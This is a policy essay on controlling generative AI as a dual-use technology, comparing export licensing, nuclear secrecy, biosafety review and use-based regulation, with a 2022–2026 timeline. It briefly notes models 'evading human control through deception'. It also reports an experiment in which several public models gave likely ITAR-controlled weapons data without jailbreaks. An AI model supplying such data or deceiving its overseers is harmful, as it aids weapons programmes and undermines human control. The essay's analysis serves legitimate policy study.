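# Regulating generative AI as a dual-use technology: the munitions analogy and the case for and against treating model development as sensitive

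## What could be controlled, and the rules it is compared to

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from large amounts of data and then produces new text, computer code, images or other material. Developers call the trained program a model. The strongest models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft a contract, repair a website and answer questions about chemistry. Some of those abilities would also help a person break into a computer network or work towards a weapon, and governments, especially the US government, have been looking for suitable rules. They have mostly looked to older rules for arms exports, nuclear materials, hazardous biology and the internet. How well an old rule works for AI depends on which part of a system officials want to control, because the parts differ in how easily someone can copy them, take them back or track their use.

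### One ability, two uses

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise seriously harmful ones. Legal definitions vary. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, distinguishes civilian uses from military ones, while US rules for research on pathogens cover any work that might endanger public health, crops, animals, the environment or national security. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech*, a briefing from a Brussels think tank, compares the two definitions and adds that the European Union's AI Act does not apply the term to AI models. The wider definition is the useful one for AI because it includes serious harm by non-military users, such as a gang that locks a hospital out of its computers.

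Finding flaws in software is the clearest example of dual use. Some mistakes in large programs let an outsider read private data or take over the machine. The company that maintains a program can use a model to find these flaws in its code and suggest repairs. An attacker can use the same model to find the same flaws, then write an exploit, a short program that uses a flaw against anyone who has not yet installed the repair. Both do the same work until they find the flaw, and the flaw does not show which of them was looking for it. If a developer removed this ability from its model, defenders would lose it too.

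In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which lists the automated discovery of software flaws among the dangers of advanced AI. The order also directs the Defense and Homeland Security departments to run pilot projects that use AI, including large language models, to find and fix flaws in the government's own systems.

The same order brought the phrase "dual-use foundation model" into US policy. It covered models that were trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (the model learns by predicting parts of the data, without human labels), had at least tens of billions of parameters, and applied across a wide range of contexts. A model also had to perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. The order's examples were giving non-experts substantially easier access to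 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful offensive cyber operations, and evading human control through deception. The third example is an odd fit for the word "use", since it can describe a model acting against the wishes of everybody involved. A model with safeguards that made it refuse every dangerous request still met the definition, which depended on the model's underlying capabilities.

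Nobody can measure such abilities in a model that does not exist yet, so the order used computing power as a proxy. Until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria, the reporting duties applied to developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ if the data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report, with the threshold set at a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that rate would reach 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. Developers had to tell the government what they were training, who held the finished model, how they protected it, and what their testers had found when they tried to draw out harmful behaviour. The order applied the term "dual-use" to AI without the licensing that normally comes with it in trade law, so developers did not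 need permission to train or release a model. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

### Five things a government might control

Most proposals begin with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Because the weights are a single digital artefact, they are fairly easy to guard on a few servers but very easy to copy once somebody gets in. The developer of a closed model keeps them on servers it controls or authorises, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody can recall a released model, and that users can get round its safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. The developer also can't track how the model is used, since it now runs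 on other people's machines. A rule about weights therefore has to take effect before release.

The weights depend on what researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, call algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines these as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight might be a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data, or a cheap method of improving a model after its main training run. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, but others fit into a few sentences. Participants in the RAND workshop thought that even the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer architecture behind modern language models,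 could have leaked through an overheard phone call. People copy an insight by understanding it, so there is no object to recall or meter.

A thief who steals a model's weights can use the model the same day. A stolen insight can't be run, but it may let the thief build several generations of models if they have the chips, data and engineers. For that reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge certain insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Weights are easier to guard, but a government that guarded only them would leave those insights unprotected.

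Training data are also files, as easy to copy as weights and as hard to recover. Recalling a data set would not remove what a model had already learned from it. For controlling data, the purpose of a data set matters more than its form. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) observes that raw data enable little by themselves, but that how they are selected, structured and labelled increasingly reflects the model's intended use. Many arms producers commission their own data sets, which officials can classify fairly easily. The broad data sets used to train general-purpose models do not indicate a specific use, and Brockmann doubts that export controls could cover them without seriously disrupting AI development and trade.

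A model's individual outputs are mostly ordinary text or code. A recipient can forward an answer to anyone, and no one can withdraw it, so the developer's only good chance to control it is to filter or refuse before it leaves the server. US export rules may already cover some answers. They apply to "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this arguably includes an answer that helps someone build tools for a cyberattack. Outputs also matter in bulk. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers to copy some of its abilities, and a million harmless answers may be more useful for that than one dangerous one.

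The last of the five items is hosted access, which means using a model over the internet without receiving its weights. It is the only one a supplier can meter and cut off. The company can count and screen requests, close an account or shut down the whole service, but it cannot retrieve answers it has already given. American export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use software running on US servers. According to Rozenshtein, this is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access. Cutting off access can also affect more people than the rule requires. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two models, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut everyone out.

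Unlike these five, the chips that train and run models are physical objects. The Centre for Future Generations says this is why regulators find computing power easier to trace than data, algorithms or models. Most export-control effort so far has therefore focused on chips.

### Four kinds of rule

Under export control, a government publishes a list of items with technical specifications and requires a licence to send them abroad. In the United States, the State Department runs the list for military items, the US Munitions List, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the list for dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A catch-all control extends the licence requirement to unlisted items bound for a dangerous end use or end user, and a "deemed export"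 rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. These rules assume an identifiable item and a detectable transfer, and general-purpose AI fits both assumptions poorly. Information normally counts as controlled technology only if a listed item specifically requires it, and SIPRI's Brockmann expects most basic learning algorithms to fail that test because they have many other applications. Transfers happen over networks, where customs officers can't see them. Material in the public domain is generally exempt, and weights that anyone can download would seem to qualify.

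Nuclear rules combine secrecy with the control of materials. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a federal commission ownership of all fissionable material and forbade the exchange of information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy. American law still treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it exists, a rule known as "born secret". Secrecy did not prevent the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of four earlier technologies, concludes that non-proliferation came to depend on fissile material, weapons tests and delivery systems, all of which inspectors can monitor. This approach assumes that the controlled items are scarce and held by few parties. In AI, advanced chips come closest to meeting that assumption, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts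 the comparison, with the United States and China holding more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI. But it also points out that AI lacks the fairly clear line between peaceful and military programmes that nuclear inspectors can rely on.

In the life sciences, institutions and funders review dangerous experiments one at a time. They look for dual-use research of concern, meaning work whose results others could readily misuse to cause serious harm. This kind of review began in the 1970s, before the term existed, when biologists voluntarily paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They met at Asilomar in California and resumed the work under guidelines they had helped write. Vermeer attributes the success to a small community, a narrow technical agenda and broad agreement on the risks. He also notes that work on cell cultures and human subjects is physical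 and already supervised. These conditions do not always hold. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes. His work breached China's regulations, and other researchers had known about it without stopping it. Case-by-case review needs projects that reviewers can recognise in advance and scientists who will submit them. It suits the largest AI training projects, because companies run few of them, but it is less suited to the cheap modifications that follow a model's release.

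Regulation of uses restricts what people do with the technology, not the technology itself. Fraud, for example, is illegal whether or not a model wrote the letter. The usual precedent is the internet. Its designers built it for open sharing and, by Vermeer's account, foresaw few risks to life or national security, whereas warnings of such risks have accompanied AI from the beginning. Regulating uses doesn't require anything in the model to be scarce or traceable, but it assumes that investigators can find the person responsible and that punishment or compensation afterwards is good enough. That is reasonable for a forged invoice but plainly not for an engineered epidemic, and much of the disagreement is about how likely cases like the epidemic are.

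### Events to December 2026

- October 2022: The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- 30 October 2023: Biden signed the order that defined dual-use foundation models.
- 2024: The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reporting under that order, found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions on open weights, and advised the government to keep the option for later models.
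- January 2025: BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put certain model weights on the dual-use control list. Trump revoked Biden's order five days later, and in a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), told officials to review every action taken under it.
- May 2025: BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- April 2026: Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing its hacking ability.
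- 2 June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government 30 days to examine a "covered frontier model", one that it designates because of its cyber capabilities, before they share it with other trusted partners.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 30 June, Fortune (2026) reported, the company announced that the controls had eased, and it restored worldwide access to Fable 5.
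- Summer 2026: Some US officials suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation from American ones, according to Tech Policy Press. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Lawfare counted Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations behind a letter against broad restrictions.
- October 2026: The government had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system.
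- 19 November 2026: BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), it had never enforced. The withdrawal removed the list entry for model weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule tightened controls on overseas data centres that rent out advanced chips to Chinese companies.

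### Where the four positions part

Some would license the strongest models as dual-use exports. Others would treat them like nuclear assets, with the state guarding the chips, the weights and the secrets of training. A more selective approach, borrowed from biology, would have reviewers judge dangerous projects and releases case by case. A fourth position is to keep development open and regulate how models are used. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for a version of this, with a healthy mix of open and proprietary models and an end to export controls that miss their aims. These positions can be combined, for example by requiring review for the few largest models and keeping the rest open.

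Their advocates disagree on six points. They draw different lessons from the years when the United States controlled encryption software as a munition, and from the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models. They dispute whether a control achieves anything once a foreign or open-weight developer releases something comparable. The American lawyers among them differ over how far the Constitution lets the government restrict the publication of models and research, since courts are hostile to prior restraint, which means banning speech before it is published. They also disagree about how much research and how many foreign staff would be lost to secrecy, and about who could check a government that reviews models in secret.

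## The case for controlling models like dual-use exports

People who want export controls on AI models begin by pointing out that training one of the strongest models takes thousands of advanced chips running for months, while copying the finished weights takes only ordinary equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, contains the fullest official version of the argument. An adversary without enough chips can't train such a model, and its architecture and code are of little use without the weights. With a stolen copy of the weights, the adversary can skip the training and use the model, and can more easily remove its safeguards.

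BIS relied on a 2024 assessment by the US Director of National Intelligence, which warned that AI models could support military and intelligence work, help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, strengthen cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Export officials already license machine tools and chemicals because of similar dangers. Supporters see no reason to treat a model file more leniently if it has the same military value and crosses borders more easily.

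The other arguments for export controls are practical. Congress has already given officials a control list, a licensing office and penalties, so they don't need to wait for a new AI law. CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing powers may in many cases already cover traditional national-security uses of AI. Licences are also more flexible than a ban, because officials can approve one buyer and refuse another, or require better security first. Officials can also act quickly, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement that American agencies publish a draft rule and take comments before it becomes binding.

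### How the American rules work

The main statute for dual-use export controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), it empowers the Commerce Department to keep a list of controlled items, require licences for them and investigate violations. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exercises those powers through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The State Department's rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), are based on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976.

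The border between the two systems depends mostly on what an item is for. Cremean (2025) explains in *AI Export Controls* that AI built into a missile or a sentry gun falls under the arms statute. Language models, cybersecurity tools and self-driving cars have enough civilian use to fall under the 2018 Act, even though an army might want them. The choice matters because the 2018 Act tells officials to weigh economic effects as well as security. When they control an emerging technology, they must consider its development abroad, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread. Cremean thinks that most controls on AI software would fail this test and that any new ones should be narrow. She points out that farmers still buy ammonium nitrate, although people can make bombs with it.

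An exporter first checks whether an item is on the list. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN) and describes an item by technical parameters. The entry for advanced chips, for example, covers any chip with a "total processing performance" (a standard measure of computing speed) of 4,800 or more, and some slower chips that pack their performance into a small area. If the item matches an entry, the exporter checks whether that entry requires a licence for the destination. If it does and no exception applies, the exporter applies for one. BIS publishes how it will judge applications, often as a presumption of approval or denial.

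Software and know-how are harder to describe this way. The Wassenaar Arrangement's lists can control a program through its own entry or because it was "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use a listed item. To be controlled, technology such as blueprints, formulae and technical assistance must be "required" to reach the performance that put the item on the list. A model that an arms company trained to steer a listed drone might well meet one of these tests, but a chatbot that can explain aerodynamics probably wouldn't. SIPRI's Kolja Brockmann adds that countries read "specially designed" differently, so the same file may need a licence in one country but not in another. He suggests new entries for particular sensitive systems, such as facial recognition.

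The catch-all controls apply to anything of American origin, including model weights, if the exporter knows that it will help develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. CSET explains that exporters count as knowing this if they see a high probability of such a use or deliberately avoid finding out. If there are suspicious circumstances, which the regulations call red flags, the exporter must ask questions before shipping.

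BIS sometimes knows more about a transaction than the exporter does. It can then inform the company, in writing or orally, that the transaction may involve a forbidden use or user. The company then needs a licence for an item that would not otherwise require one. Lawyers call the written version an is-informed letter. CSET gives the example of a foreign company about to pass an American model to a customer that BIS suspects of designing a missile. BIS would tell the company to apply for a licence and would probably refuse the application. In June 2026, the Commerce Department also told a single company, Anthropic, that it needed a licence.

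Other rules restrict people rather than items. Americans and American companies may not support foreign weapons programmes anywhere, including by making a shipment or contract easier. The ban applies whether the model they use is American, foreign or free to download. In October 2022, BIS used this power to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Congress widened the power two months later to cover support for foreign military, security and intelligence services. ITAR similarly bans unlicensed "defense services", so an American who uses an unlisted model to help a foreigner improve a listed weapon already breaks the law.

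Many of the hard cases depend on the deemed-export rule and the exclusion for published material. The EAR generally does not cover information that is available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. ITAR's equivalent exclusion, for information in the "public domain", is stricter and requires particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research that is ordinarily published.

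CSET also notes that none of these powers reach activity wholly inside the United States that involves no foreign person, or foreigners abroad whose equipment and software lack a sufficient American connection. Export controls therefore can't be used against an American criminal who uses an American model to attack an American hospital. Their supporters want to keep the strongest models from foreign armies, spies and weapons programmes, and any domestic protection is a by-product.

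### The list entry for model weights

BIS tried to put weights on the list in January 2025. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Classifying weights as technology mattered because the deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not ordinary compiled software.

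The entry required a licence to export model weights to any country, but it made an exception for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 listed places, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. These companies could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions, and could store them in other countries, except Macau and a group of countries of concern that includes China. Applications for other recipients generally faced a presumption of denial. The entry also covered weights that foreigners trained abroad if they used advanced chips or servers subject to American rules.

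The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations. Weaker models were already in data centres around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts also expected the next generation of models, trained with about that much computing power, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS called computing power a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared.

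Open-weight models were exempt from the export controls. BIS knew of none above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. It cited benefits to independent safety researchers, cyber defenders and small firms, some of which had built leading translation services on open models. Developers could also train an open model further without making it subject to the controls, as long as the extra training stayed within set limits.

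Closed models less capable than the best open one were exempt too, since a spy has no reason to steal something worse than what anyone can download. The AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body, and the Energy Department would make the comparison. The exemption was sensible, but it meant the threshold could rise automatically but not fall. As open models improved, more of the closed ones would become exempt, while nothing in the entry would cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10²⁶ operations.

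In May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying, Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule, according to *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*, a client note from the law firm Akin Gump. This instruction did not repeal the rule. On 12 May 2026, GAO decided that the press release announcing the policy was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have sent to Congress. Another law firm, Pillsbury, advised at the time that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. BIS formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, which also removed the entry for model weights.

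For eighteen months, American law contained a licence requirement that officials had promised not to enforce. This weakens the argument that export controls are useful because they can be imposed quickly. BIS could create the control without waiting for public comments, but a new administration could abandon it just as quickly. A company deciding where to build a data centre has to plan further ahead than such a control may last. Under the 2018 Act, rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely", but BIS's control was only timely.

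### One model, four transfers

Suppose an American company uses 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train a closed model that is more capable than any open model. The company then copies the weights to a foreign data centre, shows them to a foreign employee, lets customers abroad query the model, and finally publishes it.

The copy is an export because the weights leave the country. Under the 2025 entry, the company could have sent them to its own data centre in Brazil without a licence if it met the security conditions. If a Brazilian company had owned the data centre, the exporter would have needed a licence and should have expected a refusal. Now that the entry is gone, the weights are an unlisted item, and the company needs a licence only if a catch-all control applies or BIS has told it to get one.

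The employee is a foreign engineer at the company's office in California, so her access may fall under the deemed-export rule. If she opens the file of weights and BIS treats weights as controlled technology, the company has exported them to her home country. The 2025 rule accepted that reasoning but waived the licence for people employed by companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 listed places. Without the waiver, laboratories would have needed permission for many of their own researchers. The rule is harder to apply to an engineer who queries the model but never sees the weights. Any export would then be in the model's answers, and lawyers have little official guidance on those.

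The same difficulty arises when a customer abroad queries the model. The weights stay on the server, and the 2025 rule imposed no new restrictions on such access. BIS presented that as an advantage, because people everywhere could still use the model while the company kept the weights secure. In 2026 there was still dispute over whether hosted access is itself an export. Even if it isn't, the model may send the customer an answer that contains controlled information.

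Under the 2025 entry, a company that wanted to sell a controlled model's weights to one Brazilian firm would probably have been refused a licence, but it could have published them for anyone to download without one. Publication would have made the model available to every country BIS wanted to keep it from, and would also have freed competitors' closed models from control if they were less capable than the published one. An American who helped a foreign weapons programme use the model would still be breaking the law. The exclusion for published material follows long-standing practice, and a licence requirement for publication would meet free-speech objections.

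### When an answer may be military data

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) may apply to what a general-purpose model writes, even though the model itself is not a weapon. ITAR controls "technical data", which includes the information necessary to design, produce or operate a weapon on the US Munitions List. The definition depends on the content of the information, so it applies whether an engineer or a model wrote it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law therefore already covers some model outputs, and describes an experiment by the Law Reform Institute, a policy group.

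The institute worked with an expert who had previously helped the State Department decide which items fall under ITAR. They asked publicly available models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of equipment on the Munitions List, without using jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards. The expert assessed whether the answers would probably count as controlled technical data. Every model produced such information in at least one category. The institute has not named the categories, to avoid helping anyone repeat the exercise for harmful purposes.

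The test was a proof of concept. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the institute can't say whether they were accurate, and a wrong design might be useless to a foreign army. The article gives no success rates and doesn't compare the answers with what the same person could have found in a library or through a search engine. The State Department did not rule on the answers. But a determined adversary would use jailbreaks and would probably get more from the models. The result is good evidence that the legal problem exists, but weak evidence about how much military help the models gave.

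Just Security argues that developers can't always rely on the exemption for public information, even though models learn largely from public text. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that no single source contained, or go beyond them. Some of its training text may count as published under the EAR without meeting ITAR's stricter standard. And a reply to one customer doesn't become public merely because the public can use the chatbot. Neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared, so a developer's lawyers could contest these arguments.

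If the arguments are right, the developer of a hosted closed model is probably the exporter, because it decides who gets access and what the model will refuse. Civil liability is strict, so a company can be penalized without intending or knowing of the violation. It would not automatically be excused because a user tricked the model. The company would have to classify each answer before sending it, which takes an expert hours. It would also need to know the customer's nationality and location, and customers can lie about both. A reply that a Canadian in Canada may read freely could be a deemed export if the reader is a South African in the United States, and the law might forbid sending it to a Russian in Russia at all.

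The problem is more manageable inside a laboratory. Engineers may use a model that is stronger and has fewer safeguards than the public version, but their employer knows who they are. Universities and defence contractors already handle similar risks through technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access restrictions, training and audits. An AI company could adopt such a plan and log what its staff ask the model.

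Blocking every subject that the two sets of rules touch would make a model useless to the general public for much ordinary engineering, while competing Chinese models could still answer. Just Security therefore proposes strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already do. That seems right, but it gives up part of the original case for export control. Officials would have to adapt the existing export-control system considerably before it could handle millions of answers a day.

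### Finding a threshold that works

An entry on an export control list needs a parameter that an exporter and an official can both check. This is fairly easy for a chip, because an engineer can measure its performance. Nobody can read the number of operations used to train a model directly from its weights, so officials have to rely on the developer's records. Outsiders have to estimate the number, and often they can't. Our World in Data, which publishes figures compiled by the research group Epoch AI, reports that about half of the 1,102 notable models in the collection have no estimate of training computation.

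A deeper problem with using computing power as a proxy for performance is that developers change their methods. BIS defended the proxy by noting that more computing power goes with better performance, but only "given a fixed model architecture". If the computing power needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months or so, as it did from 2012 to 2023, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in January 2025 would have taken only about 1.4 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. A fixed threshold would have missed models equivalent to those it was written to cover.

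On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), provided direct evidence of this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). Had the 2025 entry been in force, Anthropic could have sent those models' weights almost anywhere without a licence under it.

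Replying to backslashN, however, another contributor, Vladimir Nesov, observed that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to lie above the threshold. Other companies seem to use more training compute. Our World in Data's highest figure is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and its top seven models all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. The threshold would thus catch some leading models and miss others, depending partly on how efficiently a company trains. That is an odd basis for a security control, because a thief would presumably prefer the efficient model, which may also be cheaper to run.

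Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had been recommending a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently. But the company was discussing the regulation of large developers in general, including a California law, not export licences. A lower threshold adds little burden if developers only have to report their models, but much more if every transfer abroad needs permission. It also faces BIS's objection to going lower, which was that foreigners may already have models of that strength.

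A more direct solution is to test what a model can do. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, describes one method, called threat simulation. For a biological attack, testers might ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the central steps, some with the model and some without it. The difference in their success rates estimates how much the model helps. The Law Reform Institute's experiment lacked this comparison, which is much closer to what an export official wants to know than a count of arithmetic operations.

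Capability tests suit export control better than rules on training, because by the time a company has weights to export, it has a finished model to test. Officials could therefore require testing before export. The 2025 entry already included a kind of test, comparing closed models with the best open one on widely used benchmarks. Those benchmarks measured general ability, but a rule about weapons would need tests of particular dangerous skills.

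Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, has warned that capability evaluations are not on track for the role that governments and companies expect them to play. A high score is fairly convincing because the model has done the task, but a low score may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, or that someone will improve it later with a little extra training. A company deciding whether it needs a licence also needs a measure that gives the same result whichever competent tester applies it, and a count of computing operations comes closer to that than a capability test. The sensible compromise is to use a low compute threshold to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which need a licence.

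Some researchers have looked for a measure between the two. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower loss generally means a stronger model, whether it comes from more chips or better methods. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss doesn't depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A licensing rule based on loss alone could therefore miss much of what makes a model dangerous. Both men proposed limits that laboratories would adopt themselves, to keep progress from moving faster than they could monitor it.

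Officials could also regulate without a general threshold. CSET suggests that where they can't write a clear technical limit for AI systems, they might control Americans' support for foreign military and intelligence services. That approach works even for open models, but it depends on finding out who is helping whom. Or BIS could name individual models in letters to their developers, as the June 2026 order did. Letters don't depend on choosing the right number, and BIS can send one as soon as it learns of a danger. But a developer has no published parameter to check, so it can't know before it releases its next model whether a letter will follow.

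## The case for treating AI like nuclear materials and nuclear secrets

Export controls don't reach an American company that trains a dangerous model and uses it only at home. Nuclear law goes further, because it governs who may hold plutonium inside the United States and can punish a private citizen for passing on a bomb design. Some people want rules that strong for the most capable AI, and what they often call "the nuclear analogy" combines two comparisons. One likens advanced chips to fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear bomb needs. The other likens algorithmic insights to weapons science. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study by researchers at two AI safety organisations, makes both comparisons but keeps them separate. Officials can count chips and inspect the buildings that house them, but to control knowledge they have to control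 what people write and say.

### Chips as fissile material

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept that both technologies depend on inputs that are hard to obtain. A bomb-maker has to enrich uranium in centrifuges or extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which few states can do on an industrial scale. The developer of a leading model needs a great many advanced chips, and few organisations own enough of them.

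The chip industry is also very concentrated. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Nvidia dominates the design of the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, relying on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Governments with influence over those three companies could estimate how many chips exist and find out who bought them. They could then license large clusters or send inspectors, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries with reactors aren't diverting uranium to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both pointed to the IAEA as an example for AI.

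An AI Frontiers essay describes the nuclear system as an export cartel whose members supply countries that want energy and refuse those that want bombs. A cartel works only while outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere, and the essay argues that this isn't true of chips. Smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of Nvidia's best chips into China, and Chinese manufacturers have a strong incentive to learn to make their own.

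Better training methods also weaken the comparison. They reduce the number of chips a developer needs, whereas no advance in physics removes a nuclear bomb's need for fissile material. If the computing power needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, as it has in the past, it will fall to one sixty-fourth in four years. A regulator who wanted to limit who could reach that performance would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, until the rules covered ordinary businesses.

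This objection looks decisive over a decade but is much weaker over two or three years. The essay concedes that export controls give a country some time before its competitors catch up, and asks what the country will do with it. Better methods also help whoever has the most chips, so the leaders can move ahead while older abilities spread. Smuggling matters less than it would with plutonium, because a few stolen kilograms are enough for a bomb, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

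Civilian use is a harder problem. According to Klyman and Piliero, a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing its spent fuel. The United States therefore seeks agreements in which other countries receive fuel and promise to avoid the steps that lead to a weapon. AI training has no such step, because the same chips doing the same kind of arithmetic can produce a model that finds new medicines and also helps someone make a nerve agent. An inspector could learn how much computing a company does but not much about its purpose. The best reply is to require permission for every very large training run, whatever it is for. That works only if larger runs produce more dangerous models. But according to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the 2025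 export threshold.

AI Frontiers also points out that even the crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes useful by degrees, as engines and aircraft did, so there is no single weapon for a treaty to ban. This is a good argument against copying the whole non-proliferation system, but it supports a policy of delay. An old-fashioned bomb still makes a country a nuclear power even if it arrives ten years late, whereas an attacker with last year's AI model has to face defenders with this year's. Each month of delay therefore helps if the defenders use it. The essay allows one exception, a breakthrough to superintelligence that gives its creator a lasting lead, though it calls the concept "ambiguous and unproven". Mark and Scher take that possibility seriously, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

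Chip controls have little effect once somebody has trained the model. Other governments can notice reactors, fuel and scientists crossing a border, but a file of weights leaves no such trail. Klyman and Piliero accept that hardware restrictions can limit who builds the strongest models, but think it is nearly impossible to stop the finished software from spreading. So anyone convinced by the materials analogy still needs a way to protect information.

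### How nuclear secrecy began

Physicists started keeping nuclear secrets before any government told them to. Quist's history of the American system, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, begins in December 1938, when German chemists split the uranium atom. Within months, researchers elsewhere had found that each split releases two or three neutrons, which can split more atoms, and many saw that a bomb might be possible. In February 1939, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to keep their results from Nazi Germany.

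Szilard's first attempt at secrecy failed. Most American and British physicists were receptive, and journal editors agreed to accept papers but delay printing them, so that authors would still get credit for being first. But Szilard could not reach an agreement with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, and some Americans saw no need for secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral attending the government's uranium committee told the scientists to impose whatever censorship they liked, since the government would do nothing. That June, the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to review papers on fission before publication and send the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers.

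Withholding one paper may have affected the war. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many of them. The paper reported American measurements showing that graphite would work very well. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had known the American result.

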